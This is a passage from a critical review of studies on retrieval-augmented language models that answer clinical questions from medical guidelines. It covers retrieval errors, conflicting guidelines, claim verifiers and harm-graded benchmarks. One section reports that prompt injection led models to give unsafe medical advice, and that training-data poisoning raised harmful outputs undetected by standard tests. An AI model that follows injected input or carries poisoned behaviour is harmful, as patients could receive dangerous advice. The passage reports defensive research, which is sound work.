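A search can return the wrong material even when the question is sound. *When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, September 2026) measured how this affects chest X-ray reporting. LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model that processes images and text, wrote reports on 100 X-ray studies. It worked from the image alone, from the image plus reports on the three most similar X-rays from other patients, or from the image plus reports deliberately chosen to describe different diseases.

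| Measure | Image only | Similar patients' reports | Mismatched reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with an unsupported finding | 32% | 80% | 98% |
| Reports with an unsupported finding that also appeared in the retrieved text | 0% | 76% | 98% |
| F1 score for findings (higher is better) | 0.201 | 0.402 | 0.043 |

To estimate how much overlap with the retrieved text would occur by chance, the team compared the image-only reports with the documents that the model would have received. Eighteen per cent of these reports shared an unsupported finding with those documents, far below 76%. With similar patients' reports in the prompt, 95% of the model's reports copied at least eight consecutive words from another patient's report that were not in the correct one. One copied phrase was "right breast is absent".

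Yet the similar reports also doubled the F1 score, because the model copied correct findings along with false ones. The underlying problem was the search, which matched images mainly on anatomy and how the X-ray had been taken. For 24 of the 28 X-rays with no disease label, it retrieved at least one abnormal report.

A stricter similarity threshold would not have helped. When the team divided the X-rays into quarters, from least to most similar to their best match, the rates of retrieved false findings were 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%. Keeping only reports that described roughly the same diseases as the X-ray removed 61% of the unsupported findings from the retrieved text and lost no useful coverage. However, that filter used the correct labels, which a working system would not have.

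We can infer little about guideline advice from the 76% figure. Much of another patient's report will be false for anyone else, whereas a guideline applies to everyone who meets its conditions, and doctors often want it copied word for word. LLaVA-1.5 was also an old model that missed most of the findings in all three conditions, so it had little basis for rejecting the text. The 100 studies came from only 27 patients, so the percentages are less certain than they look.

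The similarity score's failure is more likely to carry over to guideline retrieval, since recommendation 1.6.1 also scored highly for a patient it excludes. A guideline system could similarly put an adult dose into an answer about a child. An X-ray experiment cannot measure how often that would happen.

### Guidelines that disagree

Sometimes the search returns relevant documents that contradict one another. Guidance on myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), a long-term illness in which exertion makes symptoms worse, is one example. In 2021, NICE reversed its earlier guideline and rejected both graded exercise therapy (fixed increases in activity) and cognitive behavioural therapy as primary treatments. IQWiG, a German institute that assesses medical evidence, appraised a large trial differently from NICE and reported a short-term benefit from cognitive behavioural therapy.

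Chen (2026), in *ARCagent*, built a retrieval system for ME/CFS with a hand-made list of four such disagreements. If a question matches an entry on the list and the retrieved passages support different positions, the prompt includes an instruction to report both. Chen compared this system with the base model, Grok-4.20, and with a simpler retrieval system, on 1,200 questions of eight types. The scores are the percentage of required points that the answers covered.

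| Type of question | Base model | Simpler retrieval | Retrieval with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between guidelines | 87.6 | 86.2 | 92.5 |
| Revision history | 90.6 | 88.5 | 96.8 |
| Questions the system should decline | 76.1 | 74.3 | 81.2 |
| All eight types | 91.1 | 89.3 | 95.3 |

Simpler retrieval did slightly worse than no retrieval on all eight types, much as it did with the newer models in Hyunjae Kim and colleagues' tests. The gain from the list is less certain. The automated judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. When three medical graduate students rated a sample of answers, they scored the base model (94.1) about the same as the full system (93.6) and the simpler system lower (89.5).

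The list also covers only known conflicts, and the conflict questions were about those same conflicts. When a question doesn't match the list, the system lowers the ranking of passages marked as conflicting. If an unusually worded question failed to match, the doctor could be less likely to learn of the disagreement than with an ordinary search.

A model can fail to mention a conflict between sources without giving bad advice. When asked whether graded exercise therapy is still recommended, the base model correctly answered no and cited NICE. Chen counts this as a failure to mention the conflict because the answer left out IQWiG. The omission might not matter to a doctor choosing a treatment, but it probably would to one discussing the evidence with a sceptical patient.

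Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tested contradictions on a larger scale in *Contradictions in Context*. They took questions about 1,476 medicines from Australian patient leaflets and gave five models PubMed abstracts from 1975 to 2025. The models answered each question using each of three sets of abstracts: the five most suitable, the five that contradicted the others most, and the five that contradicted them least. The team measured how many words each answer shared with the official leaflet.

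They report that contradictory abstracts lowered this overlap by 18.2% on average, but their published scores for the five models give a mean fall of about 12%. Most of that fall probably had another cause, because overlap also dropped by about 9% with the least contradictory abstracts. Both sets left out some of the most suitable abstracts, which alone could make answers worse. Overlap was only about 4% lower with the most contradictory set than with the least contradictory one. Word overlap can also stay high when the advice is completely reversed, since "take with food" and "do not take with food" share most of their words.

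Zeng and colleagues' test remains the most direct evidence on superseded editions. Their strongest model nearly always identified that the advice had changed, though it sometimes left out part of the revision. This result for detecting conflicts is more encouraging than Javadi and colleagues', and it comes from a far more capable model.

Patients with several diseases pose a harder problem, because guidelines that are each correct for one disease can conflict. For example, an arthritis guideline may suggest an anti-inflammatory drug that a kidney disease guideline warns against. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) proposes converting recommendations into condition-action pairs so that software can detect these conflicts using logic. It cites Javadi and colleagues as evidence that conflicting documents can mislead even state-of-the-art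 models, but the largest model they tested was Mixtral-8x7B, from 2023. Little research has measured how often current models detect conflicts between guidelines for different diseases.

### Declining to answer

Chen's test also included questions that the system should decline to answer. When asked what heart rate an ME/CFS patient should stay below, the full system replied that no validated universal threshold exists. But all nine base models and both retrieval systems scored lowest on this type of question.

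A model can decline too often, so a test needs answerable questions too. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) included both kinds in its test of a general-purpose model that runs on the user's own device. The model abstained on only 30.9% of 110 questions with a false premise, and wrongly refused 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. Chen's other seven types of question serve a similar purpose, since a system that declined everything would fail them. Sambara and colleagues had no such check and acknowledge that they did not measure unnecessary corrections.

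### Deliberately planted falsehoods

The faults described so far could all arise by accident, but commercial models have also done badly when their input was deliberately manipulated. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, manipulated input led to unsafe advice in 102 of 108 simulated conversations with patients (94.4%).

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues corrupted a model's training data. Harmful responses increased by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard tests did not change, so a hospital would not have noticed the problem from those scores. Checking responses against a knowledge graph, a structured database of established medical facts, caught 91.9% of the harmful ones, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful.

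That second percentage would be much lower where harmful responses are rare. If half of the responses in the test were harmful, the check must have wrongly flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. If only one response in 100 were harmful, the check would flag about 22 of every 100 responses. Only about 4% of those flagged would be harmful, so doctors might soon start to ignore the check.

These experiments manipulated a model's input and its training data, not a guideline collection. A false document in a collection can affect an answer only if the search retrieves it, so neither 94.4% nor 4.8% is an estimate of the risk to a RAG system.

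### From fault tests to error rates in use

A fault test measures how a system behaves once a fault has occurred. Estimating the error rate in use also requires knowing how often the fault occurs. The overall rate is then a weighted average of the error rates with and without a fault, calculated as it was for questions inside and outside a guideline collection, where *π* is now the share of questions that contain a fault.

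In Allaf and Ozcan's test, 45% of the questions contained something invented (*π* = 45%), which gives an overall rate of 13.0% for errors that could change treatment. If only 1% of orthodontists' questions contained something invented, the same models' rate would be about 2.1%.

The value of a warning prompt also depends on *π*. If 1% of 10,000 questions contained an invented detail, lowering the hallucination rate on those questions from 66% to 44% would prevent 22 hallucinations. If the warning also made the model question something real in 0.22% of the other 9,900 answers, it would cause about 22 unjustified doubts.

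Researchers seldom measure *π*, but Sambara and colleagues' data give a rough value for one kind of fault. Their 1,103 questions with false assumptions made up 3.3% of the 33,090 forum exchanges they were drawn from. This is probably too low, because the team discarded some cases that lacked context, and a physician found one missed case in a sample of 60 exchanges that the software had not selected. If 3.3% of the forum's questions contain false assumptions and GPT-5 goes along with them 73% of the time, about 2.4% of all the questions would get an answer that accepts a false assumption. Doctors using a guideline system would presumably make fewer false assumptions than patients on Reddit, but they might copy errors from a record without noticing them.

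## Audits of systems that check each claim against guidelines

In a method called verify-and-revise, a verifier checks a finished answer claim by claim, and the system rewrites any claim the verifier refutes. This leaves a record of every claim, verdict and change, so people can later check whether the verdicts were right, but few studies have done so. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) examined every claim that their system's verifier rejected on its first pass and found that fewer than half were true hallucinations.

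### How verify-and-revise works

Their system answers cardiology questions in five steps.

1. GPT-5.4 answers the question in six or seven sentences. It receives no guideline text, and its instructions tell it to be specific and not to hedge.
2. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits the answer into claims and labels each one as a general guideline fact or a statement about the patient.
3. For each guideline fact, the system retrieves the five most similar chunks.
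4. GPT-4.1-mini, now acting as the verifier, compares the claim with those chunks and marks it supported, refuted or unverifiable.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the answer to fix the refuted claims and leave the rest alone. The new answer goes back to step 2, and the loop ends when the verifier refutes nothing or after three rewrites.

In the thrombolysis example, "this patient has a low bleeding risk" would be a statement about the patient. When a question describes a patient, the system does not check such statements and marks them all unverifiable, so the most dangerous mistake in that example would stay in the answer.

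Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write the first answer from memory so that they could study naturally occurring errors. A hospital would normally give the model the guidelines from the start, which greatly reduced false statements in Vollmer and colleagues' experiment. Masimov and colleagues did not test that arrangement, so their results don't show how many errors a verifier would remove from the answers of an ordinary RAG system.

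### What the verifier flagged

The 160 questions covered four European Society of Cardiology guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. One hundred questions described patients from published case reports, and 60 asked for facts. A language model drafted the questions, and an internist reviewed all of them. The team collected three first answers to each question and checked each answer with four search methods, which made 1,920 runs from 480 first answers.

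On the first pass, the verifier refuted 606 claims. The team audited each one by hand.

| Result of the audit | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: the claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| Verifier error: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| The claim is correct according to another source, and the guideline does not directly contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

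The share of true hallucinations ranged from 45% to 51%, depending on the search method. The best method stored each recommendation as its own chunk and searched only the guideline section that the question came from. Its small lead over the worst method could be due to chance, and a working system would often not know which section to search.

How to count the flags is debatable. A hospital would probably want to catch outdated advice too, and adding the 37 claims that followed another version of the guideline raises the share to 53%. Many flags were repeats, however, and counting each claim once leaves 160, of which 59 (37%) were true hallucinations.

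The labels are also uncertain. The internist, who is one of the three authors, confirmed every "true hallucination" label, but the paper describes no such review of the "verifier error" labels. When the team had GPT-5.4 judge the flagged claims again, it also refuted 113 of the 235 claims labeled as verifier errors. If GPT-5.4 was right about all 113, about 66% of the flags were justified.

The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, so even if the lowest of these figures is right, it seems to have rejected fewer than 2% of the correct ones. Errors were so rare that even this low rate produced almost as many false alarms as correct rejections. *MedProbeBench* (2026) compared the verdicts of a larger model, GPT-4.1, with those of three medical experts on 200 pairs of claims and references. It found better figures, a precision of 87.3% and a recall of 85.6%, but the model's precision could be much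 lower on answers that are mostly correct.

Most of the 59 hallucinations were small distortions of real recommendations. Twenty-five gave a wrong number, such as a shifted threshold or dose. Another 14 changed a recommendation's strength or logic, for instance by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended", and eight gave the wrong class or level of evidence. Six applied a recommendation to the wrong group of patients, and six cited a part of the guideline for something that part does not contain. A doctor would have trouble spotting most of these without checking the guideline.

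### How many errors one run catches

With any one search method, a single run flagged only 36–41% of the 59 known hallucinations, while three runs together flagged 71–80%. Masimov and colleagues therefore recommend running the system three times when catching as many errors as possible is important. Each run cost less than two cents.

That advice is weaker than it looks because every repeat began with a newly written answer. If a run did not flag an error, the verifier may have missed it, or GPT-5.4 may not have made it that time, and the recall figures combine these two possibilities. The three runs checked three different answers, so they don't show that repeating the check would find more errors in the one answer a doctor reads.

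The comparison between search methods is more informative because all four checked the same answers. Over three runs, each method missed 12 to 17 of the 59 hallucinations that at least one method caught. The 59 do not include any hallucinations that all four missed.

Requiring a second model to agree would reduce false alarms but miss more hallucinations. If the system flagged only claims that both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4 refuted, 61% of its flags would be true hallucinations by the audit's labels, up from 47% with one model, but it would lose 50 of the 284 it had caught. GPT-5.4 also wrote the answers, so it may miss some of its own errors when checking them.

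### Errors introduced by correction

Rewriting by GPT-5.4 corrected 38 of the 59 known hallucinations and weakened another eight into more defensible claims. However, the verifier had also rejected 75 correct claims. GPT-5.4 turned 15 of these into errors after the verifier had in effect flagged them as contradicting the guideline.

When the loop ended, the final answers still contained 76 claims that the verifier refuted. The audit classed 49 as errors and 27 as correct claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted. Correction had introduced 17 of the 49 errors (35%). With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from about 23% to 49%, and the range would be wider if we allowed for the same claim appearing in several runs.

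Revision can do similar damage outside medicine. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B revised its answers to school mathematics problems, it corrected 381 wrong ones but made 44 right ones wrong, 19.1% of its initially correct answers. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), researchers told five models which of their answers were right, without revealing the solutions to the others. The models then kept 97–99.9% of their correct answers. This suggests that most of the damage comes from not knowing which statements need changing, and that a more accurate verifier would therefore help more than a better rewriter.

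### What the 1.7% figure leaves out

Masimov and colleagues report that their system reduced genuine errors to 1.7% of final answers, or 32 of 1,920. This figure counts only answers in which the verifier was still refuting a claim when the loop ended, so it misses false claims that the verifier accepted.

To estimate how many accepted claims were wrong, the internist reviewed 100 of them without seeing the models' verdicts and found five errors. The sample deliberately included all 11 claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed in a set of 300, and three of the five errors were among those 11. After weighting for this oversampling, the team estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%), or about 452 of 14,274 (range 95 to 963).

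The 14,274 claims average 7.4 per run, so each answer would contain about 0.24 accepted errors on average. If the errors were independent, about 21% of answers would contain at least one, with a confidence interval of 5% to 40%. That 21% is about 12 times the reported 1.7%, though clustering of errors would lower both the estimate and its interval.

The calculation depends on which claims the 14,274 include, and the paper does not define them further. The internist's sample came from claims that the verifier had marked supported on the first pass, so the total probably counts claims of that kind. Most of them should have reached the final answer, because GPT-5.4 had instructions to change only refuted claims. The system also left unverifiable claims and statements about individual patients in its answers, but the sample included neither, and nobody estimated how many of them were wrong.

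Masimov and colleagues also describe the fall from 284 hallucinations to 32 answers with errors as roughly an order-of-magnitude reduction, but the first number is a count of claims and the second is a count of answers.

| What is counted | Before correction | After correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims before, answers after (as reported) | 284 | 32 | 89% |
| Claims that the verifier refuted | 284 | 49 | 83% |
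| The same, plus the estimated 452 false claims it accepted | 736 | 501 | 32% |

The last row is based on the assumptions that the 14,274 claims come from the first pass and that the accepted errors remained after rewriting. Under these assumptions, the reduction would be between 19% and 62% across the confidence interval, and the verifier caught about 39% of the false claims it checked. Checking probably removed errors, but far fewer than the headline result suggests.

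The five accepted errors were mostly modest. Two answers gave the threshold for episodes of rapid rhythm in the heart's upper chambers as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. A third upgraded a class IIa recommendation to class I, and a fourth excluded 130 mmHg from a blood pressure target that includes it. The fifth wrongly widened the group of patients who can safely exercise, which could matter a great deal to someone with an inherited heart condition. None of the five was an invention, and software that compared numbers and recommendation classes with the retrieved text might have caught most of them.

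### Checking answers that already used guidelines

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, tested what a verifier adds to ordinary RAG. GPT-4o wrote each answer using passages from the guidelines. It then split the answer into statements (a median of seven), retrieved new passages for each statement and marked the statement true or false. The system could also check statements about the patient against the doctor's question.

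The researchers tested the system on cancer questions, real cases from a tumour board (a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment), and neurology questions from Masanneck and colleagues' experiment.

| Question set | Questions | False statements caught | Flags that were right | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to develop the system | 50 | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
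| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Tumour board cases | 40 | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

About 41 of the 215 answers improved and nine got worse. This is better evidence for checking than the cardiology study provides, because the comparison was with uncorrected RAG answers. Still, the system missed about half of the false statements in all three sets that the team had not used for development. A single supervised rater judged the tumour board cases, where the benefit was largest.

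The verifier's flags were more often right than in the cardiology audit. GPT-4o is a larger model than GPT-4.1-mini, and each prompt included four expert-annotated examples. But the 100% comes from very few flags, since only seven of those 60 answers contained a statement marked false. Going from no examples to four raised the share of false statements the verifier caught from 44% to 78%, but lowered the share of its flags that were correct from 95% to 61%. Vladika and colleagues accepted this because they expected the rewriting step to dismiss false alarms, but the cardiology results show that relying on that step is risky.

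The 80% hallucination detection rate in the abstract was for another model, MedGemma 27B, on the questions used for development. GPT-4o detected 50% of hallucinations on those questions, 38% on the new cancer questions and 25% on the tumour board cases. Only 1–2% of statements were hallucinations, so all these percentages are based on few hallucinations.

A strong model may improve its answers as much or more by revising them without consulting the guidelines again. On an automated test of guideline adherence, fact-checking against the guidelines raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 26.5, while asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer raised it to 28.3. The two methods did about equally well for the more recent Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fact-checking clearly did better for two smaller models, and it also gives the reader a source for each statement, but it used about ten times as many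 tokens as writing the first answer.

### Fixed rules and adversarial checks

Some systems apply fixed rules instead of relying entirely on a verifier's judgement. *ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes a chatbot for the American Diabetes Association's 2025 guideline. The chatbot rejects any claim that does not cite a recommendation or table row, requires numeric thresholds to match the retrieved text exactly, and declines to answer if the evidence is insufficient. Exact matching should catch the shifted thresholds that were common in the cardiology audit.

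ClinicBot answered 19 of 30 questions fully correctly, left out minor details in ten and got one wrong. With a sample this small, the true rate of wrong answers could be as high as about 15%. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not test the same model without the guideline or audit the claims that their checks accepted.

One of their demonstrations contains an error that the number check cannot catch. A doctor asks about a man with a fasting glucose of 130 mg/dL. The system retrieves the correct range for prediabetes, 100–125 mg/dL, then states that 130 indicates prediabetes. That value meets the Association's threshold for diabetes, 126 mg/dL. The answer does recommend a confirmatory test, so a doctor might still reach the right diagnosis. The number check cannot catch the error because every number in the answer came from the guideline or the question, and the system's mistake was in applying the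 guideline's range to the man's result.

In *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) gave a single model several roles, including recommending a drug and searching the web for evidence that regulators have withdrawn it. If the model finds such evidence, the system tries another option or declines to answer. The team wrote 103 multiple-choice questions whose expected answer was a drug that regulators had withdrawn, banned or given their strongest warning. Across five models, the checks lowered the rate of unsafe recommendations from 90–99% to 36–41%.

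The system still gave unsafe answers to more than a third of the questions, although it had to search for only one kind of problem. Every question contained a fault, so the test could not measure how often the system would reject a safe drug. Some of the refusals the test counted as correct may also have been wrong, because doctors still prescribe many drugs that carry the strongest warning.

### Quoting the guideline instead of rewriting it

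*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) numbered the lines of each guideline and had a model choose the relevant numbers. Ordinary software then copied out those lines, so that the model would not rewrite them. For comparison, the model itself also copied the smallest set of sentences that would answer the question safely.

Three clinicians rated answers to 96 questions about short hospital guidelines, which averaged 746 words.

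| Rating | Line numbers | Smallest safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |

Although no major omissions were found in 96 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Much of the difference between the two methods is probably due to the instructions, because the line-number prompt told the model to include anything that might be relevant. The line-number answers averaged 109 words, compared with 45 for the other method. The clinicians also rated 4.2% of the line-number answers irrelevant, so exact copying did not always produce a useful answer.

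This approach is less practical for longer documents. When GPT-5-mini selected lines from full NICE guidelines, its answers averaged 441 words, compared with 28 for the reference answers, so a doctor would have to search the output for the relevant part. For long guidelines, Ive and colleagues had more success when one model drafted an answer from memory and another copied out the guideline sentences that supported or corrected it.

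A compromise is to let the model write freely but attach an exact quotation to every claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models this way on 222 questions about four American guidelines. Most models attached exact quotations to over 90% of their claims, but the share of claims that the quotations fully supported ranged from 13% to 78%. Claude Opus 5 attached exact quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of all its claims.

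In one answer, the model advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the drug, the dose and the purpose but did not mention 12 weeks, so a doctor would have to open the guideline to check when to start it. Such a claim may well be true. When an automated judge searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the share of its claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Asking for quotations that cover every point of a claim improved most models' results, but some claims still lacked full support from their quotations.

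## Benchmarks that grade advice by possible harm

Suppose a doctor asks how to treat a 62-year-old man with iron-deficiency anaemia, and a model recommends iron tablets and a repeat blood test in a few weeks. Both recommendations are standard, so a verifier would find support for them in a guideline, and an audit that counts false statements would find none. But the answer doesn't mention looking for the cause, which at that age could be a bleeding bowel cancer.

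To detect missing steps, researchers need a list of what a good answer should contain. Hyunjae Kim and colleagues used such lists in their expert review but weighted every must-have statement equally. In a harm-graded benchmark, experts also rate how badly each omission or inappropriate recommendation could harm a patient.

In *First, do NOHARM*, David Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of this kind from real consultations. (A different Wu led the study of citations.) The team revised it heavily in July 2026, and the figures below come from that version unless stated otherwise.

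### Real consultations and 4,249 possible actions

At Stanford Health Care, primary care doctors can send a specialist a written question about a patient. From 16,399 of these exchanges, the researchers chose 149 candidates with enough detail and clinical significance. Specialists reviewed the candidates and kept only the cases that every reviewer approved. The final set has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. The specialists also picked ten variants of each case, 1,000 in all, with changes such as an extra item of medical history that should not affect the advice.

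The cases leave out much of the context that the original questions lacked and keep much of their distracting detail. This is an advantage over experiments in which researchers wrote the questions from the guideline that contained the answers.

To list the possible actions, the team asked eight language models for both appropriate and inappropriate recommendations on each case. Merging duplicates reduced 17,278 suggestions to 4,249, or about 42 per case. Three doctors then rated each action independently, which produced 12,747 ratings.

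This method can miss harmful errors. If none of the eight models suggested an essential test, the list may not include it, and no system would lose marks for leaving it out. A system also loses no marks for a dangerous recommendation that matches nothing on the list.

### From ratings to a score

The doctors rated each action from 1 to 9 on how far its benefits outweigh its harms for that patient. A rating's distance from the middle of the scale determines the severity of an error. The grades follow World Health Organization definitions, in which severe harm shortens life, causes major lasting damage or takes a major intervention to treat.

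| Rating | Error | Severity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving the action out | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Leaving the action out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving the action out | Mild | 1 |
| 4–6 | None (experts consider the action uncertain) | – | 1/3 |
| 3 | Recommending the action | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Recommending the action | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Recommending the action | Severe | 24 |

An error counts as severe only if all three doctors agreed on the extreme rating. If two of them rated an action 9 and the third rated it 8, leaving it out counts as a moderate error.

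The main score is a severity-weighted F1, which combines precision and recall after multiplying each action by its weight:

$$P=\frac{\text{weight of appropriate actions in the plan}}{\text{weight of all listed actions in the plan}}$$

$$R=\frac{\text{weight of appropriate actions in the plan}}{\text{weight of all appropriate actions on the list}}$$

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Consider a woman with a simple urinary infection. The ratings here are invented, and a real list would be much longer.

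| Action | Rating | Weight | In the model's plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a standard antibiotic | 9 | 24 | Yes |
| Explain which symptoms mean she should come back | 8 | 8 | No |
| Test her urine | 7 | 1 | Yes |
| Order a CT scan | 3 | 1 | Yes |

Precision is 25/26, or 96%, because the unnecessary scan carries little weight. Recall is 25/33, or 76%, and the F1 score is 85%. Without the weights, all three would be 67%.

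If the plan had included the advice about symptoms but left out the antibiotic, its F1 score would drop to 42%. Another rule would then reduce the score to zero, as it does for any case with a severe error. A further rule lowers recall when a plan is much longer than the experts' reference answers, since a model could otherwise improve its recall by listing as many recommendations as possible.

The researchers chose the weights because they gave stable rankings, so the weights don't mean that a severe error is 24 times as bad for a patient as a mild one. The rankings also hardly changed when the researchers removed the zero rule and the length penalty.

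Two language models grade the plans. Gemini 3 Flash matches the actions in each plan to the list, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reviews the matches. Their agreement with three physicians on 1,410 labels had a mean kappa of 0.804, slightly above the physicians' agreement with one another (0.784). But the graders may record an omission when a plan implies an action without stating it. Wu and colleagues also call the attribution of severe harm "inherently noisy".

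### How often the advice could cause severe harm

Between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, had at least one error that could cause severe harm. (The abstract gives a maximum of 22.6% for the 28 models in the main analysis.) Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

For comparison, the researchers scored a plan that only reassured the patient. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any system's.

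A plan that does nothing fails by omission, so the 37% also indicates how many cases included an action that all three doctors considered essential. In most of the other cases, no system could have made a severe omission. If omissions account for about 80% of each system's rate, the worst system left out something essential in about 20 of those 37 cases, and the best in two or three. In a clinic, the same systems' error rates would rise or fall with the share of questions that involve an essential step.

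Doing nothing is also a weak baseline, because the patients in these cases already had a doctor who was concerned enough to write to a specialist. The team's trial of 101 physicians, covered in the next section, provides a more useful comparison.

Omissions probably predominate partly because of the benchmark's design. The graders can mistake an implied action for a missing one, and they ignore harmful recommendations that are not on the list. But expert reviews with different designs also found many omissions. For example, clinicians in Lewis and colleagues' review found that omission was the main reason for unsafe answers from models given the NICE guidelines.

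The 1,000 variants add less information than their number suggests. Results for versions of the same case were similar, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.5 to 0.85, where 1 would mean that every version gave the same result. For *m* versions of each of *n* cases and a correlation of *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 11 versions of 100 cases, this gives between 116 and 183 cases. A measured rate of 2.9% on a sample that size is compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 8%.

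Scores on general benchmarks are a poor guide to which of the leading models gives the safest advice. Across all models, a typical benchmark of knowledge or general ability accounted for 53% of the variation in severe error rates, but in the top half of models it accounted for only 9%. Some of that drop is expected, because the top models differ less from one another and chance therefore accounts for more of the variation.

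The team also had models review and revise one another's plans. Severe errors became less common when the strongest of the three models wrote the final version, but other arrangements did not reliably help. A reviewer with the whole case can add a step that the first answer left out, unlike a verifier that checks one claim at a time.

### The December 2025 version

Many articles still quote figures from the original version, which differed in more than its list of models.

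| | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share of cases with potential for severe harm | 22.2% | 24.6% |
| Omissions as a share of severe errors | 76.6% | Over 80% |
| Main score | A combination of safety, completeness and restraint | Severity-weighted F1 |
| Weights for mild, moderate and severe errors | 1, 5, 25 | 1, 8, 24 |
| Best score | 62.3% | 86.15% |
| Physicians compared with the models | 10 | 101 |

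LiSA, a tool from the medical reference publisher AMBOSS, scored highest in both versions. Its score rose from 62.3% to 86.15%, but the researchers changed the scoring formula between versions, so the tool may not have improved by that much.

The December figures also use two units. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that the worst systems made more than 40 severe errors per 100 cases, but no system made severe errors in more than 22.2% of cases. The worst systems must therefore have made more than one severe error in some cases.

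### Whether retrieval made the clinical tools safer

In the July version, the four systems with the lowest rates of potential severe harm were all clinical tools that use retrieval: LiSA, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health. The differences among the four were not statistically significant.

Wu and colleagues did not run any model both with and without retrieval, so they cannot separate its effect from those of the tools' other features. Retrieval may have helped, since a guideline passage can supply a step that a model would otherwise leave out. But the tools differ from general models in many other ways. Doximity, for example, also uses medical calculators, structured drug information and feedback from doctors who edit its answers, according to *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI* (Mullie, 2026).

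One of their experiments suggests that instructions explain part of the gap. When the prompt asked for completeness, the general models did better and the clinical tools did worse. The general models had evidently left out some steps they could have supplied without any documents. The tools may already have had instructions to be thorough, so a further request could have led them to add inappropriate actions or incur the length penalty. Explicit, itemised plans would also score better with a grader that penalises unstated steps.

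The tools' lead is also inconsistent across tests. In December, LiSA made 11.9 severe errors per 100 cases, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small general-purpose model, made 11.8. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* lists overall scores of 62.3% for LiSA, 59.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 59.0% for Glass Health and 58.3% for GPT-5. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* describes a *Nature Medicine* study that compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on the study's medical benchmarks, though such benchmarks don't necessarily measure harm.

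Retrieval does not always reduce omissions. In Hyunjae Kim and colleagues' review, it made answers slightly less complete. A convincing test would give one model the NOHARM cases twice, once with guideline passages and once without, and keep the instructions and answer length the same. Until someone runs that test, the July results are good evidence that these four products did well on these cases, but they only weakly support any explanation of why.

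### Companies' claims to be first

The companies behind all four tools sell or advertise to doctors or hospitals. Three of them published their own accounts of the July results within two weeks of one another.

Mullie, Doximity's head of medical AI, wrote on 15 July that its tool had outperformed OpenEvidence and the leading general models. The post's web address contains the phrase "ranked 1 overall for safety". On 28 July, AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) put LiSA first, with the highest F1 score and potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases, which matches the lowest rate in the paper. The paper found no significant differences among the four tools, so it doesn't support a claim that any one of them is safer than the others. The claim that the four tools outperformed general models has much better support, at least on this benchmark.

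Doximity later republished the post, nearly unchanged, as *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026). In the October version, Doximity no longer claims that its tool outperformed OpenEvidence and does not explain the change.

OpenEvidence (2026) advised readers to take the benchmark "with a grain of salt" and emphasised how often physicians in the trial had chosen its product. Those choices show that the product was popular, but a doctor can prefer a tool without being able to tell what its answers leave out.

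AMBOSS had also claimed first place in February, in *Ranked #1 in Stanford–Harvard NOHARM Study for clinical care safety* (2026). It did have the highest overall score in the December version, but Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer severe errors.

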